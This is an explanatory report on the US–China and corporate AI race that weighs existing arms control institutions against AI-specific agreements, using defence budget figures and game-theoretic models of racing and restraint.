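# Slowing the AI arms race: existing arms control institutions and AI-specific agreements

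## What is meant by an AI arms race, and the two proposed remedies

An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up faster because the other does. The standard examples are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear build-up of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Over the past decade, politicians, officials and company heads have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI). Foreign Policy (2019) reported that US presidential candidate Andrew Yang told a debate audience in late 2019 that the country might already be losing the AI arms race to China. In a November 2025 executive order, reproduced on Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* page, President Donald Trump declared that America is "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI.

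In an AI arms race, a state or company that fears a rival will get ahead expects to gain from moving faster or cutting safety work. This expected gain is called the racing incentive. There are two main proposals for weakening it. One is to use existing arms control institutions, meaning the treaties, forums and inspectorates that states created for nuclear, chemical and other weapons. The other is to write AI-specific agreements, which range from a joint declaration or an incident hotline to a treaty with hard limits. It is difficult to say which would weaken the incentive more without first asking who is racing whom, and for what.

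### Three competitions under one name

Armed forces compete over military AI, which covers autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action), software that proposes targets, and software that helps commanders direct a battle. Many states take part, and much of what they buy is recognisable as military equipment.

The United States and China also compete over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, where the prize is larger and less clearly defined. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain the reasoning. A system that matches the best humans at most cognitive tasks could soon lead to one far beyond them, known as superintelligence, and some strategists believe that the first country to get there could dominate the rest. In 2024 a commission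 that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for that purpose. In May 2026 Trump put off an order on voluntary federal review of new models because, he told reporters, he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. A weaker order followed on 2 June (Ferguson, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). It is less clear whether China has the same goal. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on superintelligence, in which case the United States would be racing because of what it fears China will do.

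Companies compete with one another in frontier AI. Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, counts about five contenders, though he allows that there may be only two or as many as a dozen. Their motives are commercial. According to *AI and Arms Races*, from the foreign policy think tank CEPA, the leading firms do not build weapons, and revenue and market share are the most reliable signs of who is ahead. Ferguson thinks rivalry between states worsens the rivalry between firms, so calmer relations between Washington and Beijing would give American companies less need to behave ruthlessly.

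The differences matter because a remedy for one kind of race may not slow another. Even if every state obeyed a ban on autonomous weapons, companies could still train larger models, and an army could comply with a cap on model size while fitting a small, cheap model to a drone. Treaties bind states, so they apply to companies only where governments impose the obligations on them.

### Whether "arms race" fits

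Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) is the classic case against the phrase "AI arms race". Scharre, a defence analyst at the Center for a New American Security, argued that AI, like electricity or the internal combustion engine, is not itself a weapon, and that the biggest advantages it brings a country may well be civilian. He then applied Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which two or more states must raise military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their military rivalry and not domestic politics. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and their foreign and defence policies must depend heavily on each other. Wallace put ordinary growth in defence spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation; in an arms race it exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

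Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capability and interdependence, but he argued that they did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated American military spending on AI research and development at $5 billion for fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of a defence budget of more than $700 billion. Private investment was larger, but most of it did not go into weapons, so counting it would only make the word "arms" less accurate.

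Scharre's argument has a weakness, because Wallace's thresholds concern growth and Scharre's figure is a share of defence spending. A budget line of 0.7 per cent is too small to push total defence spending into abnormal growth, which is enough to support Scharre's conclusion, but the line itself could be doubling every year.

Scharre did not think the competition was harmless. He preferred to call it a security dilemma, in which the steps that make one state safer make its rivals less safe. States might automate more and more of their forces to match their rivals' speed, or field systems before testing them properly. As an example of haste, he cited the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft whose developers were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard. That hazard later caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The programme manager blamed a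 funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so the case shows how haste can reduce testing but not how much haste rivalry causes.

The spending figures have risen a lot since 2021. For fiscal year 2027 the Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion, 44 per cent more than Congress enacted for the year before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). That increase would exceed Wallace's 25 per cent threshold after adjusting for any plausible rate of inflation. The White House's *Rebuilding Our Military Fact Sheet* (2026) compares it to the increases just before the Second World War.

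The AI share of this is harder to pin down. The trade publication MeriTalk reports $58.5 billion for AI and joint command systems, including $46 billion for a multi-year "sovereign AI arsenal". Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, gives $29.5 billion for secure data centres and AI supercomputers under the arsenal programme, which is probably part of the larger sum. The $58.5 billion is about 4 per cent of the request, compared with Scharre's 0.7 per cent, but it includes command networks and several years of money, while the older estimate counted only research and development. If the Pentagon spread the arsenal money over five years, it would spend about $9 billion a year, less than double the 2020 estimate even before adjusting for inflation.

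Drone budgets and production targets are also weak evidence of how many autonomous weapons the United States will own, because a drone that a human pilot steers to its target is not an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon wants $53.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which oversees unmanned systems, up from $225.9 million, according to Task & Purpose's *Pentagon's drone strategy calls for putting $54 billion DAWG in the fight*. The new figure combines all unmanned programmes for the first time, and the group could take up to five years to spend it. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that $16.9 billion is for unmanned systems, $14.4 billion is for defences against them, and only $4.5 billion is for "collaborative autonomy", the item whose name comes closest to AI. Most of the rest is for logistics. On 14 October 2026, Defense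 Secretary Pete Hegseth said he needed roughly $50 billion, though it is unclear whether this is the same money, and spoke of hundreds of thousands of one-way attack systems this year and millions later.

These are also only requests. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress had passed neither of the two annual defence bills by early September, and nearly all the drone money depended on a separate budget bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* adds almost $92 billion to the ordinary request for drones and other items, but the senators doubt that "one-time infusions of cash" will achieve much on their own. They put even this record budget at 3.22 per cent of gross domestic product, well below the Cold War average.

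The sceptics now have a stronger case on Wallace's other conditions than on the amount of spending. One condition is that both sides accelerate. China's official defence budget has grown by single-digit percentages in recent years, and Beijing publishes no figure for military AI, so public budgets cannot show that it is matching the American increase. Wallace also excludes growth with domestic causes, and some of the American growth has such causes. The *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since 2025, lists how the department would spend an extra $350 billion. The largest heading is the defence industrial base, at $113.1 billion, and its aims include reviving American industry. "Next generation technology and autonomy" is second, at $102.5 billion. In *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a Cambridge anthology from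 the Bennett School of Public Policy, the historian Lawrence Freedman argues more generally that domestic pressures can drive such competitions as much as geopolitical necessity does. Other contributors worry that the phrase "arms race" may help to bring one about.

The largest sums are in the race between companies. Ferguson lists as one constraint on AI whether capital markets can finance up to $9 trillion of capital expenditure over the next five years. The full $9 trillion would average $1.8 trillion a year, more than the American defence budget request. He puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to the US government's AI Safety Institute, at $10 million.

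By Wallace's definition, there is probably still no AI arms race, though this is much less clear than in 2021. One government has now asked for growth at arms-race rates, but its rival has not visibly followed. Frontier AI fits the plain definition, where each side speeds up because the other does, better than military AI does, at least on the American side. Trump delayed model review because of China. An agreement would have to address reasons of that kind, whatever the competition is called.

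### The two remedies

Five institutions make up most of the existing route:

- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), of 1980, restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through separate protocols, and since 2017 an expert group under it has discussed autonomous weapons, with a report due to the treaty's review conference in 2026.
- The First Committee of the UN General Assembly debates disarmament and international security and drafts resolutions that do not bind states.
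- The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), of 1968, recognises five nuclear-armed states and obliges its other members to forgo nuclear weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that those members do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), of 1993, bans chemical weapons outright, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verifies the destruction of stockpiles and inspects chemical plants.
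- The Biological Weapons Convention, of 1972, bans biological and toxin weapons but has no inspectorate.

AI-specific agreements are a more varied group. Governments have issued declarations of principle, such as the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged the risks of frontier AI. Governments have also opened bilateral channels, including the one for AI incidents that Washington announced in September 2026 after talks with Beijing. Several authors have proposed treaties with binding limits, for instance on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ferguson wants a détente between the superpowers based on AI arms control, though in June 2026 he saw little sign of one. Companies also make pledges, such as the voluntary accord that executives signed at the White House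 on 29 September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*).

| Route | Arrangement | Subject | Members | How it decides | Inspection powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing | CCW | Particular conventional weapons; autonomous weapons under discussion | 128 states | Consensus | None |
| Existing | UN First Committee | Disarmament in general | All 193 UN members | Majority vote, not binding | None |
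| Existing | NPT with IAEA | Nuclear weapons and material | About 190 states | Consensus at review conferences; votes on the IAEA board | Regular inspections in states without nuclear weapons |
| Existing | CWC with OPCW | Chemical weapons | 193 states | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote | Regular inspections; short-notice ones at a member's request |
| Existing | Biological Weapons Convention | Biological and toxin weapons | Nearly 190 states | Consensus | None; members can complain to the UN Security Council |
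| AI-specific | Declarations | Principles for safe or responsible AI | States that choose to sign | Signatories agree on a text | None |
| AI-specific | Bilateral channels | Incidents and crises | Two governments | Both must agree | None |
| AI-specific | Proposed treaties | Limits on frontier AI | The United States and China, in most designs | Varies by draft | Varies; often checks on chips and data centres |
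| AI-specific | Company pledges | Safety tests and internal controls | Firms that sign | Each firm for itself | None for governments; outside auditors in some |

No existing arms control institution has both inspectors and a mandate over AI. The IAEA and the OPCW have inspectors but no authority over AI. The CCW has taken up autonomous weapons, but it has no inspectors, and any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. AI-specific agreements address AI directly, but their inspection powers exist mainly in drafts.

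### Why American officials say "super intelligence"

Readers of American documents on AI agreements now need to know that "Super Intelligence" and "SI" can mean AI. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use these terms instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", except in statutes and older documents. The official reason, in the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, is that today's systems far exceed what the field's founders had in mind. Trump himself told the United Nations that the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Week's *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* quotes that remark and also quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who called the change "just marketing". Hindustan Times cites a poll that gives his view some support, in which 71 per cent of respondents preferred stricter guardrails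 on AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

The new name, "SI", means the same as the old one because the order keeps the existing legal definition. That definition, as Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. Spam filters, for example, meet this definition. Researchers use "superintelligence", in one word, for AI far more capable than people. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which may bring the two meanings closer together. Under the order's definition, an American offer of talks on "SI" does not by itself commit anyone to discuss AI of the kind researchers mean.

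## Why states and companies race, and what an agreement would have to change

A government or company may race even though it would prefer that nobody did. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, explains this in two simple ways, as a prisoner's dilemma or as an assurance game. An agreement that works in an assurance game can fail in a prisoner's dilemma, so it matters which one the AI race resembles.

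### The prisoner's dilemma: racing pays whatever the rival does

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the prisoner's dilemma to set out the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks. In the dilemma, each side does better by racing, whether or not its rival races. The table shows a standard version, with side A's payoff first in each cell and side B's second.

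| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A therefore races, and B reasons the same way, so each gets 1 although each could have had 3 if both held back. The payoffs in both games are illustrative. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say the same of their own figures, where only the ranking of the outcomes matters.

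When the sides play only once, a promise to hold back is worth little, because each gains by breaking it. Prospects improve if they face the same choice again and again, since either can answer cheating by racing from then on. Let T be the payoff from racing against a rival that holds back (5), R the payoff from mutual restraint (3) and P the payoff from mutual racing (1). Let d be the weight a side gives to the next period compared with the present one, and k the number of periods before the rival answers cheating. Permanent restraint is worth R/(1 − d). A cheater collects T for k periods and P in every period after that, which is worth [T(1 − d^k) + P·d^k]/(1 − d). Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

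d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If d is 0.9, d^k is 0.53 for a delay of six periods and 0.48 for seven, so restraint holds only if the rival responds to cheating within six periods. The total payoff is 30 from restraint, 28.7 from cheating with a six-period delay, and 30.9 from cheating with a seven-period delay.

The deadline is much tighter when a lead is worth more. If T is 9, the right-hand side rises to 0.75 and the rival must respond within two periods. President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote, implies a very large T. A low d also shortens the deadline. With T back at 5 and d at 0.7, the rival has one period to respond. Leaders can have a low d without being short-sighted, because d also reflects the chance that there will be no next period. A government that expects the race to end soon in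 one side's decisive victory has good reason to discount later periods heavily.

The formula may also overstate how well agreements deter cheating, because it assumes that the cheater loses its advantage as soon as the rival responds, and a lead in AI might last longer than that. If the cheater still earned 2 per period after the response instead of 1, the deadline would fall from six periods to three, and if it earned 3 or more, no response after the first breach would deter it. This is why arms controllers worry about breakout, in which a party cheats on or leaves an agreement and then rushes to gain a decisive capability.

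### The assurance game: each side races because it expects the other to

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set up the prisoner's dilemma in order to reject it. They argue that haste raises the risk of catastrophe, that advocates of racing may overestimate what the winner gains, and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race too. If they are right, holding back together with a rival may be better than beating it, and the payoffs look more like this:

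| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Here R, the payoff when both sides hold back, is 4; T, the payoff from racing while the other holds back, is 3; P, the payoff when both race, is 2; and S, the payoff from holding back while the other races, is 0. If A were sure that B would hold back, it would hold back too. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing only if p is 2/3 or more. If p is 60 per cent, A races, even though mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides.

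In this game, mutual restraint is stable without punishment, but so is mutual racing, and fear alone can sustain a race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. Public talk of a race may similarly do harm by lowering each side's estimate of p.

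The level of danger may determine which game the parties are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose progress raises the chance of a disaster that wipes out both firms' profits. When this risk is low compared with the profits from further progress, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, a firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops, as in the assurance game. Two parties can also disagree about the danger. If one thinks the risk is small and has the payoffs of the first table, while the other has those of the second, the first will race and the second will race in response.

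*Racing to Ruin* opens with some evidence of what company heads want. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take this to mean that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. The answers also fit the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players would rather all pause than all race, but each would race if the other paused and it could pull ahead unpunished. Executives can also say they are willing to pause without committing to it.

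Recent models differ on whether danger encourages restraint. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the fear of coming second is so strong that players race however large the shared catastrophe would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), danger does encourage restraint, partly because the risk depends on the leading firm's position. A leader that slows down makes itself safer at once, even if its rival does not follow. This result would be less reassuring if a trailing firm's system could cause the disaster just as easily.

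### Trading safety for speed

Both games treat racing as all or nothing. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and each decide how much safety to give up for speed. Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster.

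A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge: the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each knows only its own; or each knows everyone's. In the first case, with n teams and enmity e, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if that expression is negative. Adding teams or increasing enmity raises the probability. A higher μ lowers it, because teams then differ more in capability and cutting corners is less likely to change who wins. The table applies the formulas for all three cases to illustrative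 values.

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Risk if teams know nobody's capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know even their own capability, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would help them win. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take the big risks, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When everyone's capability is public, the leader gives up a lot of safety if the runner-up is close behind. Private knowledge is therefore safer than public knowledge, except in the last row, where enmity is low and teams differ little in capability.

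The rule that more teams mean more risk also has an exception. When each team knows only its own capability and μ is high, extra teams make it less likely that a weak one wins. With e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues still conclude that merging teams is usually better.

The safest case is probably no longer achievable. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to it, because the teams knew their resources but had little idea how hard AI would be to build. Companies today can test each other's released models but often cannot see what a rival has built internally, so their situation is somewhere between private and public knowledge.

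The model is also limited by its assumptions that the team with the best score always wins, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that teams choose only once, so they can't watch a rival and respond. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes another assumption, that a disaster affects every team equally.

### When openness about capabilities raises the danger

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the model. Of two competing states, the one with the better score is more likely to win, but not certain to. How much more likely depends on a number m, which they call the decisiveness of the race. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins about 60 per cent of the time if m is 2 and 98 per cent of the time if m is 20. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees a win.

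Public knowledge then has two opposite effects. When states learn they are far apart, they compete less because the laggard sees little point in taking risks, but when they learn they are close, they cut safety to get in front. In an example with enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. Below that, a small lead brings too little advantage to justify the risk, and the first effect is stronger.

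Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the belief by boasting about mass production. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Openness would have helped in that case. But the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957 intensified the race by revealing that the contest was close, which pushed Washington to speed up a programme it had treated as a low priority. The cases make the mechanism plausible, but they are weak evidence that the model is right, because the researchers chose them to illustrate it.

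The development of the atomic bomb suggests that a race can become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb would work, and secrecy and spending grew. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology improves on an existing one. That arguably describes much of frontier AI, where developers have made much of their progress by scaling up known methods. But nobody has measured m for AI, and an unexpected breakthrough could still overturn a lead.

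In the extended model, the loser can also cause a disaster, for instance by running a dangerous test before the winner finishes. Both states then spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version probably fits AI better than the original does, since several developers run powerful systems at the same time.

These are still one-shot models, so information can reveal who is ahead but cannot help anyone keep an agreement. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a steady, slower rate. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk disaster. If this risk is low enough, they cannot sustain permanent pacing, in which neither goes faster than safety research allows. At intermediate risk, pacing and racing are both stable. At high risk,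 pacing is still stable but unconditional racing is not. Faster safety research and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

The middle range resembles the assurance game. In one example, a leader considers slowing down until its rival catches up, but the rival will race whatever happens. The leader would earn 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing, so it races for a gain of only about 1.5 per cent. It would slow down if it expected its rival to do the same after catching up.

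Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival releases a model. In the middle range, pacing survives only if this detection delay is short enough, because a cheater can use it to build a permanent lead. The longest tolerable delay depends heavily on the danger. With the profit figures from the example above and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 per unit of time whenever a firm is ahead of safety research, the delay can be up to about 0.61 units. If the disaster rate is 0.6, it can be only about 0.09. The units are arbitrary, but the comparison suggests that parties who see less danger in racing need much faster detection. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who work inside companies as one way to shorten the delay.

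More transparency does not always help, even under an agreement. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can stop permanently, each learning only after a delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may ever stop, which makes disaster certain. A shorter delay rules out that outcome but gives each firm a reason to wait for confirmation that the other has stopped first. When the firms trust each other moderately, faster detection can at first eliminate an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and restore it only when detection becomes very fast.

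Openness does the most harm when small leads decide the race, the rivals are bitter and have no agreement, and it shows them that the lead is narrow. Once there is an agreement, the bigger problem is usually that a party learns of cheating too late. An agreement might avoid some of the harm from openness by limiting what inspectors publish. For example, they could confirm that a company is below a limit without telling its rivals how far behind they are.

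### How companies' motives differ from states'

Companies have less reason than states to fear a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh model a disaster as costing a firm only its future profits. They note that firms that also counted the harm to society would find it easier to hold back. A government that takes the danger seriously has to count at least the harm to its own population.

Losing a race may harm a state more than a company. A company that falls behind loses revenue, but its staff can join the winner and its owners can sell to it. A state has neither option. Emery-Xu and colleagues identify two sources of enmity between states: existing hostility and the power that the technology would give the winner. They doubt that the United States would have taken the same risks in developing the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany.

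Rendall and colleagues point out that states have sometimes started preventive wars because they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. They doubt that the United States or China would attack the other's AI programme now, since both have nuclear weapons and superintelligence is still hypothetical. But they think a clear runaway advance could change that. AI also makes such fears harder to calm, because capabilities are harder to count than missiles and each side may reach its own conclusion about who is ahead.

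Companies can also use the state's motive for their own purposes. In August 2026, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall et al.). Such a policy would benefit Meta commercially whether or not it made the United States safer.

More companies than states are serious contenders, so a pact between two firms leaves others free to take their customers. But companies answer to governments, which can change their incentives with fines, licences or liability. No authority can do the same to the United States and China, so an agreement between them has to seem worth keeping to both.

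### What an agreement can change

There are five levers, and their effect depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, for example, trust has no effect, because each side would race even if it were certain the other would not. The figures below show the effect of changing one payoff at a time in the games above.

- The prize for winning. If T falls from 5 to 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, the rival has ten periods to answer cheating instead of six. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples in *Racing to Ruin* shows how competition for market share raises the prize. If a lead brings no extra share, the firms stop at a technology level of about 1.0, but with a fairly strong link between lead and share they may go on to about 3.5. Joint projects could reduce the prize, as could promises to share extreme profits.

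- The cost of losing. If holding back against a racer pays 1 instead of 0 in the assurance game, a side needs to be only 50 per cent confident in its rival, down from 67 per cent. Stafford and Trager, in *The IAEA Solution*, propose a pact of this kind, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Relations matter as well. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that a laggard in a moderately hostile rivalry does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. This lever cannot stop cheating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation is to exploit a rival that keeps its word.

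- Beliefs about the rival. In the assurance game, an agreement succeeds if it raises each side's confidence above the threshold. A costly and visible step, such as halting a large training run, should be more persuasive than a declaration, because a party that meant to race would be less willing to take it.

- Speed of detection. The clock in the prisoner's dilemma runs from the first breach until the other side acts. Time spent arguing over evidence therefore counts as much as time spent finding it, and good inspection methods are of limited use if the parties need a year to agree on what the inspectors found.

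- Penalties. If a cheater gets −3 per period after the response instead of 1, the deadline moves from six periods to thirteen. A return to racing is the simplest penalty, and a believable one in the prisoner's dilemma, since neither side would then want to hold back alone. It also cuts the honest side's payoff from 3 to 1. Sanctions could hurt the cheater more, but they deter only if it expects other states to bear the cost of imposing them.

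## How talk of a race could speed up development

Race talk means public statements that describe AI development as a race or arms race that a country must win. It can describe an existing race, and it may also help start one or speed it up. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of race talk alongside those of an actual race, which include cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted that such talk partly reflected real changes. Research groups were competing for a small pool of talent, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Changing the language alone would therefore not end the competition.

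Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called the idea of a race towards decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that rivals can never recover, a "dangerous fiction" that could fulfil itself. He claims that China is not in this race, which is a question for the next section, and that the United States could cause China to join by acting as if it already had. If China is already racing as fast as it can, American talk can't speed it up much.

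Talk of a race could speed up development by lowering trust between rivals, helping companies win public money, defeating regulation, or discrediting people who argue for restraint.

### Who has used the China argument

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, traces how the American technology industry has used the threat of China to support its policy requests. The Transformer article, written by one of the four, draws heavily on it. The table lists some of the main cases.

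| Who used the argument | When | For what | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, to US intelligence officials | 2017 | Billions of dollars in government funding | One official concluded that it was a sales pitch |
| Palantir and Scale AI, two defence contractors | Early 2020s | A larger Pentagon budget for AI | The request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 |
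| National Security Commission on AI, a federal advisory body | 2021 | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment | The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and equipment in October 2022 |
| A campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | 2024 | Defeat of SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models | The governor vetoed the bill |
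| OpenAI, in comments on the federal AI Action Plan | 2025 | Faster data centre construction, more government use of AI, looser copyright rules for training data | The plan promised faster construction and procurement, and discouraged state AI laws |

The last column lists what happened next, but those events may have had other causes. The Trump administration, for instance, already wanted fewer rules before OpenAI sent in its comments.

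The article also discloses that its publisher's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. It has supported think tanks that helped shape the Biden administration's China policy, and it has close links with Anthropic. A publication with this funder might be expected to favour AI regulation, but the article also criticises policies that the foundation's grantees promoted.

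These works also do not independently corroborate one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh was an author of the 2018, 2025 and April 2026 papers, and Hashim edits Transformer. But much of the record is testimony, advertisements and official submissions that anyone can check.

### Less trust that the other side will hold back

In the assurance game of the previous section, each side holds back only if it is at least two-thirds confident that its rival will do the same. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of American restraint at 70 per cent, and speeches about winning lower their estimate to 60. They would now race, although nothing about the technology or its dangers has changed. Washington would see China speed up and would lose confidence in Chinese restraint. Talk matters most when confidence is close to the threshold. If Beijing already put the chance at 20 per cent, more speeches would not change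 its decision.

Talk of a race can also change what each side thinks it stands to win or lose. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread view among American policymakers and think tanks that whoever first reaches something like AGI wins. A government that believes this expects to gain more from racing and lose more by coming second. This effect may do more damage than the loss of trust, because it operates even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where trust makes no difference.

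Chinese officials also talk of a race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a 2018 speech in which President Xi Jinping told officials to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2023 China's ambassador to the UN accused "a certain developed country" of pursuing technological hegemony. In April 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master high-end chips and basic software, but also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges". Americans can quote that speech to argue either for racing or for talks.

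The effect of race talk is hard to separate from the effect of actions. Governments know that their rivals make many speeches for audiences at home, and they probably discount those speeches. Beijing learned more about American intentions from the chip restrictions of October 2022 than it could have from any speech. Race talk may still have had an effect, because it helped win support for the restrictions.

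### Public money and contracts

Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia do. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Such contracts speed up development by paying for staff and computing power and by giving firms a customer they are unlikely to lose. They may also alarm the rival government, which can see the spending in budget documents.

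The Pentagon figures in the table imply growth of about 31 per cent a year, but they don't show how much of that growth came from lobbying. ChatGPT was released and AI became much more capable over the same period, so the armed forces would probably have bought more of it anyway. Scharre's estimate of $5 billion for 2020 is several times larger than the table's figures, which must therefore cover a narrower set of programmes.

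Public contracts are also small next to private investment in frontier AI. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But race talk can also attract private money. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in an essay that the survival of the free world was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing and energy. Shortly afterwards he started a hedge fund, which now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He therefore has a financial interest in persuading others of the essay's argument, though he may also believe it himself.

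AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* points out that American firms could win support from other governments, since many governments want a chance to compete. If so, talk of a race between two countries could increase spending in countries that had no part in it.

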